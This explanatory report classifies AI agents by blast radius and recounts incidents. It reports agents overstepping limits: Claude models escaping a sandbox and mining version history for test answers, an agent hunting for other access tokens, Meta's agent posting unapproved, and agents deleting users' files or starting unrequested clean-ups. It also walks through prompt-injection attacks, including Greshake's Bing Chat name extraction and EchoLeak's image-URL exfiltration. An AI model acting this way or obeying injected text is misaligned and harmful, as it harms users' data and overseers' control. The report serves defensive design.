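# Blast-radius categories for AI agents, from text-only assistants to organisation-wide agents

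## What a blast radius is, and the eight categories of agent

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can plan, act through tools and observe the results. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in a program that supplies a task and a list of tools, such as searching a folder, running a command or sending an email. The model produces text that names a tool and specifies how to use it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer, a time limit is reached or a person stops it.

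The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance lists much the same parts: a model, external tools, external data, memory and a planning workflow. Such agents take on loosely specified goals and work without constant human attention, and some start other agents to handle parts of a job. The guidance ties the risk directly to an agent's privileges, meaning what other systems permit it to do.

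An agent's blast radius is the data, systems and people that one failure can affect before something outside the agent stops it. For example, an invented travel firm has 300 staff, each with a mailbox, and keeps 40,000 customer records. It takes 600 bookings a day, backs up its systems every night, and runs an assistant for refund questions. If the assistant can only write replies, a failure gives wrong answers to the people who asked. If the firm then gives it a login to the customer database, a failure can affect 40,000 people, even though the model and its instructions haven't changed.

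### What counts as reach

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) defines the radius more precisely, as every resource and effect that a single mistake or compromise can reach before the system requires a new authorization decision. Such a decision is a point where a person or a separate control can still refuse. If the travel firm grants a login in January and it still works in June, no one has made a new decision in between, so whatever the login opens is inside the radius. A spending cap can also stop the agent from outside, as can an engineer who sees an alarm and cuts the connection. The agent's own checks don't count as a stop, because whatever went wrong may have affected them too.

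Finding the blast radius requires knowing the agent's effective permissions: everything it can do with the credentials, files, network routes and tools within its reach, whatever its instructions say. This is usually more than its developer had in mind when choosing its tools. Jarmak gives the example of an agent that has no permission to delete a backup but might still be able to take on the role of backup administrator, edit the access rules, find an administrator's stored token (a digital pass), or get an unrestricted helper service to do the deleting. An inventory of only the agent's named tools would miss all four methods.

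An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do, and most failures do far less. An agent that could delete every customer record may only ever misspell one customer's name. The firm is relying on luck and the model's good behaviour to prevent the damage within that radius.

### Two parts of risk, and why a prompt lowers only one

Anthropic's engineering account *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of the expected loss per task.

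Suppose an agent handles all 600 of the travel firm's daily bookings and fails badly once in every 10,000. That is about one bad failure every 17 days. A model ten times as reliable would still fail badly about every five and a half months. However rare the failures are, the damage each one does depends on whether the agent could reach only the booking it was handling or the whole database.

Anthropic reports that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood of failure, while the possible damage has grown with the models' abilities and access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, an idea it would have rejected a year earlier.

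A prompt, the written instructions a model receives, affects only likelihood. If the travel firm adds "never delete a booking" to its agent's instructions, the model becomes less likely to try. But the login still has the right to delete, so the database will run a delete command from that login whether the command came from a misreading, a trick or a bug. Jarmak argues that the warning changes the instructions of a process but leaves it exactly as capable as before. Anthropic groups training and classifiers (models that screen for trouble) with prompts, because they shape what an agent tends to do, not what it is able to do. Removing the login's right to delete lowers the other factor, because the command then fails whatever led the model to issue it.

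Good prompts are still useful because they reduce the number of bad proposals and the reviewing that people have to do, as Jarmak grants. Jarmak's support for containment consists of incident reports and accounts from single organisations, with no controlled comparison. This hardly matters for the narrow claim about prompts, which anyone can check by trying the forbidden action with the agent's own login and seeing whether the system refuses. But incident reports can't show how much harm containment prevents across many firms, or how much useful work it blocks.

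### Where the ideas come from

Most of these ideas are much older than language models. In the 1970s, computer scientists had to share large machines among many users and worried about programs that other people had written.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Even if the program can read only what the customer gives it, it can do harm in two ways. It may do its job badly, which the wrong output will reveal, or it may leak the data to the program's owner, generally without any sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and listed channels that a designer would have to close. These ranged from the obvious, such as a file left in the owner's directory, to the strange, such as data encoded in the program's bill for its services or in the load it put on the machine, which a second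 program could observe.

Two of Lampson's observations apply to agents almost unchanged. First, confinement is a constraint that someone imposes on a program when it runs, not a property of the program, and the same is true of a model's reach. Second, if a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, that program must be confined too, or confining the first achieves little. This problem arises every time an agent calls a tool.

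The usual remedy, least privilege, also dates from that decade. It is one of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), and it means that a program or user should hold only the privileges the job requires. The paper's main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error, which is the blast-radius argument, though the paper doesn't use that term. Today's version adds a time limit, so a program gets only the permissions its present task needs, for only as long as it needs them.

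Saltzer and Schroeder also explained why effective permissions are hard to work out. To learn whether a user called O'Hara could access a certain file, one must check whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara can change the rule about who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may change that rule, and so on. Least privilege can also cause problems. Jarmak cites one organisation's account of a year of agent deployments, in which very narrow permissions left agents reasoning from incomplete information and broad ones let small mistakes grow large. The suggested solution is to set read and write permissions separately, so that an agent can read much more than it can change.

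The third idea comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned the file's name gave it to the compiler as the place to put some optional output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing data was lost.

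The user had no right to access that file and never accessed it directly. The compiler's code was correct until someone gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy traced the fault to a program with "authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, and no way to keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both names a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would write its output only to a file for which the user had supplied a token.

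Agents are prone to becoming confused deputies. In a hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent that installs software patches has broad write access to company devices. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch everywhere and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

Almost any text a language model reads can direct what it does, whereas the compiler needed someone to run it and supply a file name. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a document. An agent reads a document so that the document will affect what it does next. As Jarmak points out, the model therefore cannot identify hostile text by checking whether the text influenced it, because honest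 evidence influences it too.

Developers have made such attacks much less likely to succeed. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, roughly 0.1 per cent of single attempts against its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded. When attackers had 100 attempts and the attack adapted as it went, they succeeded around 5 to 6 per cent of the time. These are a developer's figures for its own model on one benchmark, but they show that attacks can still succeed, and an attacker who can send email for free has no reason to stop at one try.

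The phrase "blast radius" came to AI agents from cloud engineering, where it described outages. Slack, which runs a workplace messaging service, spent a year and a half moving its most critical user-facing services to a "cellular" design, partly to limit the blast radius of site failures. This design divides a service into separate cells so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others. Tang (2024), in *Blast Radius Reduction for Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, a conference talk from Huawei's research centre in Ireland, measured the radius by how far a failure spreads and how long it lasts before the system recovers. Recovery time is easy to forget with agents, but losing a file for a week is usually worse than losing it for a minute.

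### Three sources of failure

Failures of an agent start in one of three places, in Anthropic's sorting.

- User misuse: someone directs the agent to do harm, whether from malice or from carelessness, as when a user runs a destructive command without understanding it.
- Model misbehaviour: the agent does something harmful that no one asked for.
- Outside attack: an attacker gets at the agent through its tools, its files or its network connection. This covers prompt injection and also ordinary break-ins to the software around the model.

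Better models have a mixed effect on the second group. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are also better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Its Claude models have escaped a sandbox (an enclosed environment that limits what a process can use) to finish a task, and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test.

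The sources of failure also overlap. An employee who pastes a stranger's instructions into an agent as a favour is both a careless user and an attacker's instrument. But the source doesn't change the blast radius. If a password never enters the agent's environment, no careless user, inventive model or attacker can get it out. It therefore makes sense to sort agents by what they can reach, since anyone patient enough can list an agent's permissions without having to predict which kind of failure will occur.

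### The eight categories

The scale below orders agents by what they can reach, from a page of text to the systems of a whole organisation.

| Category | What it adds to the one before | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Text-only | The starting point: text for a person to read, and nothing else | A chatbot drafts a letter that the user copies out |
| 2. Read-only | Opens files, pages or records without changing them | An assistant answers questions from a folder of company policies |
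| 3. Write-capable | Creates, edits or deletes files | An assistant rewrites a report in a shared folder |
| 4. Command-executing | Runs programs and commands on a computer | A coding assistant installs a package and runs the tests |
| 5. Networked | Sends data to other computers over the internet | A research assistant fills in a form on a website |
| 6. Tool-connected | Acts inside outside services and accounts, through connectors (software that links an agent to a service) | An assistant reads a mailbox and moves appointments |
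| 7. Production-connected | Changes production systems, the live ones on which customers or daily business depend | A support agent issues refunds in the live booking system |
| 8. Organisation-wide | Works across many departments' systems and accounts, often alongside other agents | An agent sets up a new employee's email, payroll and building pass |

This is a working scale, and no standard defines its eight categories, but product designers have used some of the same divisions. When Anthropic launched Claude Code, its coding agent, the program could read freely but had to ask before writing, running a command or using the network. These are the steps from category 2 to category 5.

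An agent in a high category may lack some of the kinds of reach in the lower ones. A support agent that issues refunds in a live booking system is in category 7, but it may have no way to run a command or open a website. The number therefore gives the furthest kind of reach an agent has, and someone still has to write down which of the lower kinds it also has. A higher number doesn't always mean a worse accident. A read-only assistant with all 40,000 of the travel firm's customer records can do more harm than a coding agent that runs commands on an empty test machine. Autonomy, which is how far an agent acts without a person's approval, is separate from what it can reach.

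It helps to compare the categories by what an agent can expose, what it can change, and how long its effects take to undo. The first two follow Saltzer and Schroeder's old distinction between the unauthorised release of information and its unauthorised modification. They also named a third kind of harm, denying people the use of a system, which counts here as a change. The question about time is Tang's second dimension, with one addition. Because some effects can be undone only in part or not at all, reversibility here covers whether and how completely an effect can be undone, as well as how fast.

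At the travel firm, the first question is about 40,000 customer records and 300 mailboxes, and the second is mostly about the bookings. For the third, the nightly backup limits what the firm can recover. If an agent wrecks the booking database just before the next backup is due, the firm can restore last night's copy but will lose up to 600 bookings, which staff must piece together from emails and payment records. If an agent sends the customer records to a stranger, restoring the backup doesn't help, because the stranger still has a copy.

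## 2022 to 2023: assistants that only produce text, and assistants that read

In late 2022 it was natural to think that a system that only produces text can do no harm by itself, because a chatbot's answer appears on a screen and nothing else happens until a person acts on it. This view is still common. Hartmann's *What AI Agents Are and How to Classify What's on Your Estate*, a guide from the security company Mondoo, contrasts an agent that can delete a database with a chatbot whose errors only waste the user's time.

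A text-only assistant (category 1) has no tools or credentials, so it can't itself do anything beyond answering. But the people who read its answers have permissions of their own, and they sometimes use those permissions to act on its advice.

### When people act on the text

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died in Ontario, went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. According to its answer, a passenger who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's actual policy, on a page the answer linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets at full price, applied for the reduction within a week, and tried unsuccessfully to get it over the next few months.

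In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the company's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the right answer was on another page of the site. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

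Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and given the date it may not have used a language model. A small-claims ruling in one province also settles little about the law elsewhere. But the same thing could happen with any chatbot, and to more than one customer. Suppose the travel firm's refund assistant, which has no access to any data or tools, gives three customers a day a wrong answer about bereavement fares, and nobody notices for 90 days. If the firm owed each of those 270 customers what Air Canada owed Moffatt, it would owe about C$176,000.

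In March 2026 The Information reported, from internal messages and an incident report, that a Meta engineer had used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* recounts that another employee then followed the advice, which was wrong. As a result, engineers without authorisation could see large amounts of company and user data for almost two hours. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

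Meta's response partly resembled Air Canada's. In NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, a spokesperson said the agent had only answered a question, and that the engineer could have avoided the problem by knowing better or doing "other checks". This argument is fairer to a professional engineer than to a grieving customer. Meta also said that no one had mishandled user data and, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the access.

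Strictly, the Meta agent wasn't text-only, because it could post to the forum. If it had needed approval to post, the first engineer might have caught the mistake. But the data was exposed only when someone who could change access acted on the post. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output". So the blast radius of a text-only assistant depends on who reads its output. A mistake that costs a traveller a few hundred dollars can expose a company's user data if the reader is an engineer.

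### Containing a text-only assistant

Both companies had a safeguard. Air Canada's answer linked to the correct policy. Meta's agent had a footer identifying it as automated, and the employee's reply showed that they knew this. Neither safeguard stopped the reader from acting, so a firm shouldn't count on either and needs a check between the text and the action.

The travel firm can add checks to the assistant's output. For questions where a wrong answer is expensive, ordinary software can display the approved policy word for word while the model handles the rest of the conversation. Staff can also compare a sample of the assistant's other answers with company policy each day. These daily checks won't prevent the first wrong answer, but they limit how long the assistant keeps giving it. At three questions a day, catching the bereavement mistake on the second day would cut the number of affected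 customers from 270 to about six.

The person who acts on the advice can also verify it first. Requiring a check before the action works better than warning people about chatbots. If a second engineer must approve every change to access rights, the company has some protection whether the bad idea came from a model, an old manual or a tired colleague. The Tech Portal's *Rogue Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data to engineers* (2026) reports that Meta revoked the unintended permissions and reviewed how it deploys agents, but it names no source for either claim.

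Firms should also limit what users paste in. Employees often use chatbots that run on another company's computers, so whatever they paste leaves the firm. Hartmann counts this as a data exposure whatever the model does next, and notes that some employees paste proprietary code into chat windows, sometimes using personal accounts. A travel clerk who pastes in a spreadsheet of 500 customers has disclosed 500 records, even though the assistant can't open the customer database. The firm can provide a company account, under a contract that covers how long the vendor keeps the text, and install software that blocks anything resembling a card or passport number.

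Pasted text can also carry an attack. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which a website adds an instruction to text that a visitor copies, and the visitor pastes it into a chatbot without noticing. Reading the text before sending it is an easy defence, but it depends on the user being there to read it, and in 2023 software began to fetch text itself.

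### Reading brings in other people's instructions

Within a few months of ChatGPT's release, Greshake and colleagues listed Bing Chat, Google's Bard, Microsoft 365 Copilot and many ChatGPT plug-ins. Some could search the web, and others could read a person's documents or mail. A sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser let Bing Chat read whatever page the user had open.

Greshake and colleagues named indirect prompt injection and showed that the attacker didn't have to be the chatbot's user. Until then, people had mostly thought of prompt injection as something users did to get around a chatbot's rules.

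The weakness comes from how these assistants combine text. When a user asks a question, software searches for relevant pages or files, joins what it finds to the developer's instructions and the user's question, and gives the model the result as one stretch of text. The model bases its continuation on all of it, so a sentence in a retrieved email can affect the answer in the same way as a sentence from the user.

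Databases have a similar weakness, in which an attacker types a command into a form that expects a name. Programmers can fix it by sending the command and the contents of the form separately, so the database never runs the contents as a command. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out that this kind of fix doesn't work for language models, because natural language has no fixed format to check against. The same words, "send the report to Anna", may be an order or just a line in an old email.

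Developers try to label outside text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. Microsoft (2025) describes Spotlighting, a technique that puts random markers around outside text, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes it. Developers then instruct the model not to obey anything in that text. Microsoft classes this as a probabilistic defence, meaning it makes an attack less likely but can't rule it out. The markers and the rule about them are only more text in the model's input, and the model may still follow instructions in the outside text.

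Greshake and colleagues tested the idea in two settings. They built their own applications on OpenAI's models, with mock tools and prepared content, so that no real system was affected. They also tested Bing Chat, by hiding instructions in web pages on their own computers and opening the pages beside the chat. In one session a researcher played a journalist asking about the next day's weather. The researchers had hidden an instruction to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, but hadn't suggested how. Bing Chat's replies moved from the weather to the user's plans, then to work, then to whether the user wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link with the name encoded in the address.

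Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it followed the same prompts when they came from a page. In most cases the injected instructions kept working for the rest of the conversation. The paper demonstrates these attacks but gives no success rates. A similar attack on code-completion tools worked in small examples and became much less effective inside larger programs. The systems tested are long out of date, but the explanation remains relevant because current assistants still combine instructions and retrieved text in one input.

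The researchers also got Bing Chat to summarise search results wrongly. A read-only assistant thus has all the problems of a text-only one, but an outsider may now be the source of the bad advice. If the travel firm's assistant reads a hotel's website for a clerk, an attacker who has altered the site could try to make the assistant report that the hotel has new bank details.

### EchoLeak: how a read-only assistant can send data out

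An assistant that can only read can still send data out. Fetching a web page or an image requires sending its address to a server, and the address can contain data.

Microsoft describes how this becomes a leak. An injected instruction makes the model include an image in its answer, with a piece of the user's private data in the image's address. The user's browser requests the image in order to display it, and whoever runs the server now has the data. A link can do the same, but only if the user clicks it. (An agent with its own internet connection doesn't even need the browser, which is a problem for category 5.)

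In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found such a leak, which they named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in Microsoft's office programs that can read the mail and files that its user can open. As Reddy and Gujral reconstruct it, Copilot couldn't send email on its own, and the attacker had no account at the victim's company. The attacker only had to email an employee instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, its search could pick up that email along with internal documents. Copilot's answer then included an image address containing internal data, and displaying the answer sent the data out.

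Microsoft had three safeguards against this, and all failed. A classifier that looked for injections let the email through because it was worded like a normal message to a person. A filter that removed outside links from answers missed one form of link. A browser rule allowed images only from approved addresses, but an approved Microsoft service would pass requests on to other sites.

The attack could reach anything that Copilot could retrieve for that employee. Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June. The fix was on Microsoft's own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the flaw stayed open for about four months after its discovery and a victim would have noticed little.

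Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral treat EchoLeak as the first real-world case of its kind and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, called it an extended version of a leak already seen in a dozen products. Willison's account seems closer to the truth, since Greshake and colleagues had got Bing Chat to put a user's name into a link two years earlier. EchoLeak was new in that a stranger could cause such a leak in a widely used business product without the victim clicking anything.

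Microsoft's fixes mostly blocked the routes by which data could leave. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips some kinds of link and embedded image from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain contexts. Microsoft says it also blocked some untrusted links and, after a separate report from the researcher Johann Rehberger, leaks through displayed images. It calls these defences deterministic because they work even when the model has followed the attacker's instructions.

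Such a defence only works where someone has installed it. In May, Willison (2026) reported on another Microsoft system, in which messages sent by an agent could load outside images when the user opened them. The data at risk included links that let anyone who has them download a file.

### How often injections still work

On the benchmark that Anthropic cites, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on single attempts and 5 to 6 per cent after 100 adaptive ones. Repetition alone could explain the increase, so it does not prove that attackers learn as they go. If each attempt had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. That is higher than the rate Anthropic measured, but rounding may account for the gap, since a true rate of 0.06 per cent per attempt would give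 about 5.8 per cent.

A hundred attempts is also not many. In a public contest run by Microsoft, more than 800 people submitted over 370,000 prompts to try to get past defences against prompt injection, an average of roughly 460 each. If Anthropic's benchmark rate held for real mail, an attacker who made 100 attempts on each of the travel firm's 300 mailboxes would get into 15 to 18 of them. The real rate could be higher or lower, because a benchmark's attacks and tasks may be easier or harder than the ones a firm meets.

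Anthropic concludes that defences in the model will never be fully effective and can't be relied on alone. Microsoft advises organisations to assume that indirect injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it. Both companies have good reason to advertise how well their models resist attack, so their agreement carries some weight.

### Does read-only access have a blast radius?

In Hartmann's classification, the blast radius of a bad decision by a read-only agent "is zero because no action can change state". This is nearly right for his example, a code-suggestion tool that reads only the file a programmer has open.

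Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, takes the opposite view. Huang was objecting to a scale from Amazon's cloud business that files read-only systems under "No Agency". A read-only agent still decides what to search for, which sources to open and how to combine the results. Huang names four risks:

- The agent may gather sensitive data and leak it.
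- It may open personal information that its task doesn't require.
- Someone may infer a confidential fact from its answers, even if no single record states it.
- An attacker may use it to map where an organisation keeps its data.

Hartmann and Huang disagree less than they seem to. Hartmann counts only changes, and elsewhere in the same guide he warns that text sent to a model's provider may include personal data and passwords. Huang still considers reading less risky than writing. If the blast radius includes the data that a failure can expose, as it does in this report, EchoLeak shows that the radius isn't zero, because the attack could have taken an employee's files without changing any of them.

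Reading is less risky than writing, but it is harder to say by how much. Huang proposes a score that gives read-only agents 1 point, write-only agents 2 and agents that do both 3, then multiplies this by 1 to 3 for how independently the agent works. A fraud monitor that reads payment records all day without supervision scores 3, while an agent that needs human approval for every change it writes scores 2. Yet Huang describes the fraud monitor as the lower risk. The score also leaves out how many records an agent can open and how sensitive they are, which largely determine the risk of a read-only agent.

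Anthropic advises that an agent with read-only access to a database can be deployed far more broadly than one that writes to a live system. That is sensible for preventing damage to the database, but less helpful for preventing a leak of 40,000 customers' passport details.

For the travel firm, the number of records at risk depends on whose login the assistant uses. Suppose each clerk can open the records of 2,000 customers. If the assistant reads with the rights of the clerk who is asking, one successful injection can expose those records. If it uses a shared service account, a single login the software uses for everyone, the same injection can expose all 40,000. A shared account is easier to set up, and clerks may never notice the difference in normal use.

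### Containing an assistant that reads

The most useful limit is therefore to retrieve only what the person asking has a right to see. The database or search system has to enforce this before any text reaches the model. Giving the assistant the shared account and instructing it to show clerks only their own customers' records would recreate Hardy's confused deputy, because a clerk could use the assistant's permissions to reach other records. Huang warns about this problem.

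The firm must also keep different users' sessions apart. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (November 2026) described internal posts in which Meta employees worried that the company's Muse agent was mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. The posts don't prove that a leak took place, but an agent that mixed up accounts in this way would undo any limit based on who is asking.

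Limiting an assistant to the user's access rights makes a leak smaller but doesn't prevent it. EchoLeak worked even though Copilot read with the employee's rights. This limit also does little when the user is a finance director who can open nearly everything. Microsoft lets organisations label sensitive files and control which of them Copilot may use, even when the employee could open them directly.

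Limits on volume help to catch a leak in progress. For a moderately independent read-only agent, Huang suggests a cap of perhaps 100 queries a minute and an alert when one session opens more than 10,000 records. These limits would be far too high for the travel firm. At one record per query, an agent could copy a clerk's 2,000 records in 20 minutes without triggering the alert. A refund question normally needs one customer's record, so an alert at 20 records would make more sense.

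The other main measure is to stop the chat window from loading remote content automatically. The firm can block all outside images, or allow them only from a short list of addresses. EchoLeak shows that someone must check what each approved address can do, because a service that forwards requests can send them on to any other site. Links need similar treatment. The software can remove those that point outside the firm, though this is inconvenient when a clerk wants to visit a hotel's website.

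Reddy and Gujral also recommend keeping outside content separate from internal documents. This is hard for the travel firm because its refund requests arrive as emails from strangers. One solution is to run the model twice. The first run reads the email without access to customer records and passes on only a booking number, which ordinary software checks against the sender's address. The second run opens that one booking and never sees the email. An instruction hidden in the email then can't make the model leak customer records, but the assistant also can't consider the customer's explanation, so a clerk has to read it.

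## 2023 to 2025: agents that change files and run commands

Before 2023, someone who wanted to use code from a language model usually had to copy it into a file and run it. Two kinds of product removed that step. Auto-GPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, ran on the user's own computer and called OpenAI's GPT-4 model in a loop. It could write files and run code there, and it asked the user to approve each step unless the user turned approval off. A few months later, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users Code Interpreter, which ran the model's programs on OpenAI's servers. It worked on copies of files the user had uploaded, so a faulty program could not damage the originals.

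Coding agents became everyday tools in 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Programmers start these agents in a terminal, a window for typing commands, and the agents work on the real files in the programmers' folders. Anthropic argues that a coding agent is of limited use without access to files, commands and the network.

### What OpenAI advised in 2023

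In 2023, when few people relied on such agents, OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. In it, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues recommended that a person approve any action too important to get wrong, such as a large, irreversible payment. For actions that were easier to undo, the user could read a record afterwards. An agent could also stop periodically until a person reauthorised it, a second AI system could check its work, and a sandbox could limit what it reached.

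The paper describes weaknesses in human approval, automatic checking and sandboxing. Someone who must approve many actions can't think about each for long, so approval may become a "rubber stamp". A hidden instruction that hijacks the agent may also hijack the system checking it. Existing sandboxes might not contain a very capable agent. Makers of coding agents have since tried all three measures, and Anthropic has published figures on how well approval and automatic checking work.

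### What can go wrong when an agent writes

A write-capable agent (category 3) can overwrite files, delete them, or leave something in them that causes trouble later.

Adversa AI, a security company, describes a case in which Gemini CLI overwrote a user's files. The user, who was on Windows, had asked the agent to reorganise a folder. The agent tried to create a new folder and failed, but assumed it had worked and began moving files there. Windows PowerShell renames a file when the destination of a move doesn't exist, so each file got the same name and replaced the one before, until only one was left. The agent never checked whether the files had arrived, and the user never got them back. Gemini CLI can run commands, so it belongs in category 4, but an agent that could only move files might have made the same mistake.

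Overwriting can be harder to notice than deletion. If the travel firm's assistant deletes the refund policy, the next clerk who needs it will notice it is missing. But if the assistant changes "14 days" to "40 days", the file still exists under the right name, and each nightly backup copies the error. By the time a customer quotes the wrong figure, the firm may have no backup from before the change.

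In early 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, to organise his wife's desktop. According to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, he gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. It deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. Docker sells tools for isolating software, so it has a reason to collect such stories. Still, the case shows that an instruction offers little protection when the agent is able to delete the whole folder.

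The third problem arises because agents read what earlier runs have written. Many keep notes between sessions, load a file of project instructions when they start, or return to the same working folder every day. Anthropic warns that if an injected instruction gets into any of these, the agent will load it again every time it starts. A read-only assistant that opens a malicious email is usually affected for only one conversation, but an assistant that can write may copy the email's instruction into its own notes, where it remains even after the email is deleted.

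Suppose the travel firm's assistant keeps a file called "How we handle refunds" and updates it from correspondence. A stranger emails the assistant and persuades it to add that refunds over C$500 go to a new account. The assistant then repeats this to every clerk who asks, and the clerks have no reason to suspect that it came from an email sent three weeks earlier.

### Containing an agent that writes

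The simplest boundary is a folder. Claude Cowork can access only the folder the user has selected, and Anthropic offers three modes for it: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. Companies can also limit which folders their staff may select. A folder can contain a link to somewhere else, so the software must check where the link leads before approving access. If it checks only the link's own address, an agent can use the link to get out of the folder.

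A mode without deletion would suit an assistant that edits letters, since it has no reason to delete any. Such a mode should also have protected the Davidovs' photos, because the limit would have applied to the files and not just to the agent's instructions. But permission to write generally includes permission to replace what is already there, so an agent that can't delete a letter may still be able to blank it. The firm therefore also needs earlier versions it can restore.

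Programmers usually use version control software such as Git, which records each set of changes they save to it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that lets Claude edit files inside a project without examining each edit, because people can review the changes in version control. This is reasonable, but Git can restore only what someone has saved to it, and one command can discard everything else. Git also normally keeps its history in a hidden folder inside the project, so an agent that can delete the project can delete the history with it.

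Jarmak therefore advises that no credential available to an agent should allow it to delete or rewrite recovery copies, or shorten how long the firm keeps them. The agent can still see when the last backup ran. The system that stores the files has to enforce this limit. In one of Jarmak's test set-ups, the files belonged to a different account on the computer, so the operating system refused the agent's attempts to change them.

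The travel firm can apply this to an assistant that drafts replies. The assistant has one folder of 500 drafts, and a server keeps the old versions where the assistant can't change them. If a bad instruction makes it replace every draft with the same apology, a clerk can restore yesterday's versions in a few minutes. No customer will have seen the apology, because the assistant can't send anything. The clerk should also restore the assistant's notes, because the bad instruction may be saved there and ruin the drafts again.

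### Why a command line is a larger step

Running commands lets an agent do much more than editing files does, because a command can be a whole program. It can delete a folder, install code from a stranger, change the computer's settings or read the passwords saved on it. A file-editing tool takes only a file name and some new contents, and the surrounding software can check the name before the edit is made.

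The operating system runs a command with the permissions of the user's account, whether the user typed it or an agent produced it. Unless something else limits the agent, it can therefore do everything the account can do. According to Gadget Hacks, OpenAI's Codex ran on Windows under the user's own account, with unrestricted reading, writing and network access, until March 2026.

A list of permitted commands gives limited protection. Jarmak points out that the same command-line program may both read data harmlessly and make destructive changes. Blocking the program stops useful work, but if it is allowed, the agent can still use an option it has been told to avoid.

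Users also write very broad lists. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allowed Python, which permits nearly everything because the agent can write and run any program, including one that deletes files.

An agent can misuse this access even when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic calls an agent "overeager" when it tries to help but does more than the user authorised. In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, an agent failed to log in to a service and began searching the computer's settings for other access tokens, which might have been meant for a different task. In another, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it,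 though it might have belonged to someone else.

### Coding agents that deleted their users' files

On most computers, a user's documents, photos and settings are in one home folder, which the user's account can delete without further permission. Willison (2025) records a December 2025 case in which Claude Code ran a command to delete some project folders but added `~`, the symbol for the home folder, at the end. The command deleted most of the files on the user's Mac. Docker describes another case, in which Claude Code accidentally created a folder named `~`. When it tried to delete that folder, the command line read the name as the user's home folder and deleted that instead.

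The best-documented case came in July 2026 and involved Codex running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that Matt Shumer, a technology investor, said it had removed almost all the files on his Mac. Joey Kudish, a developer, said the agent finished his task correctly and then started a clean-up he hadn't asked for. It gave a second agent a wrong or incomplete folder address, and that agent began deleting files from his home folder. Kudish recovered from backups. A third user reported damage to a live database, which falls under category 7.

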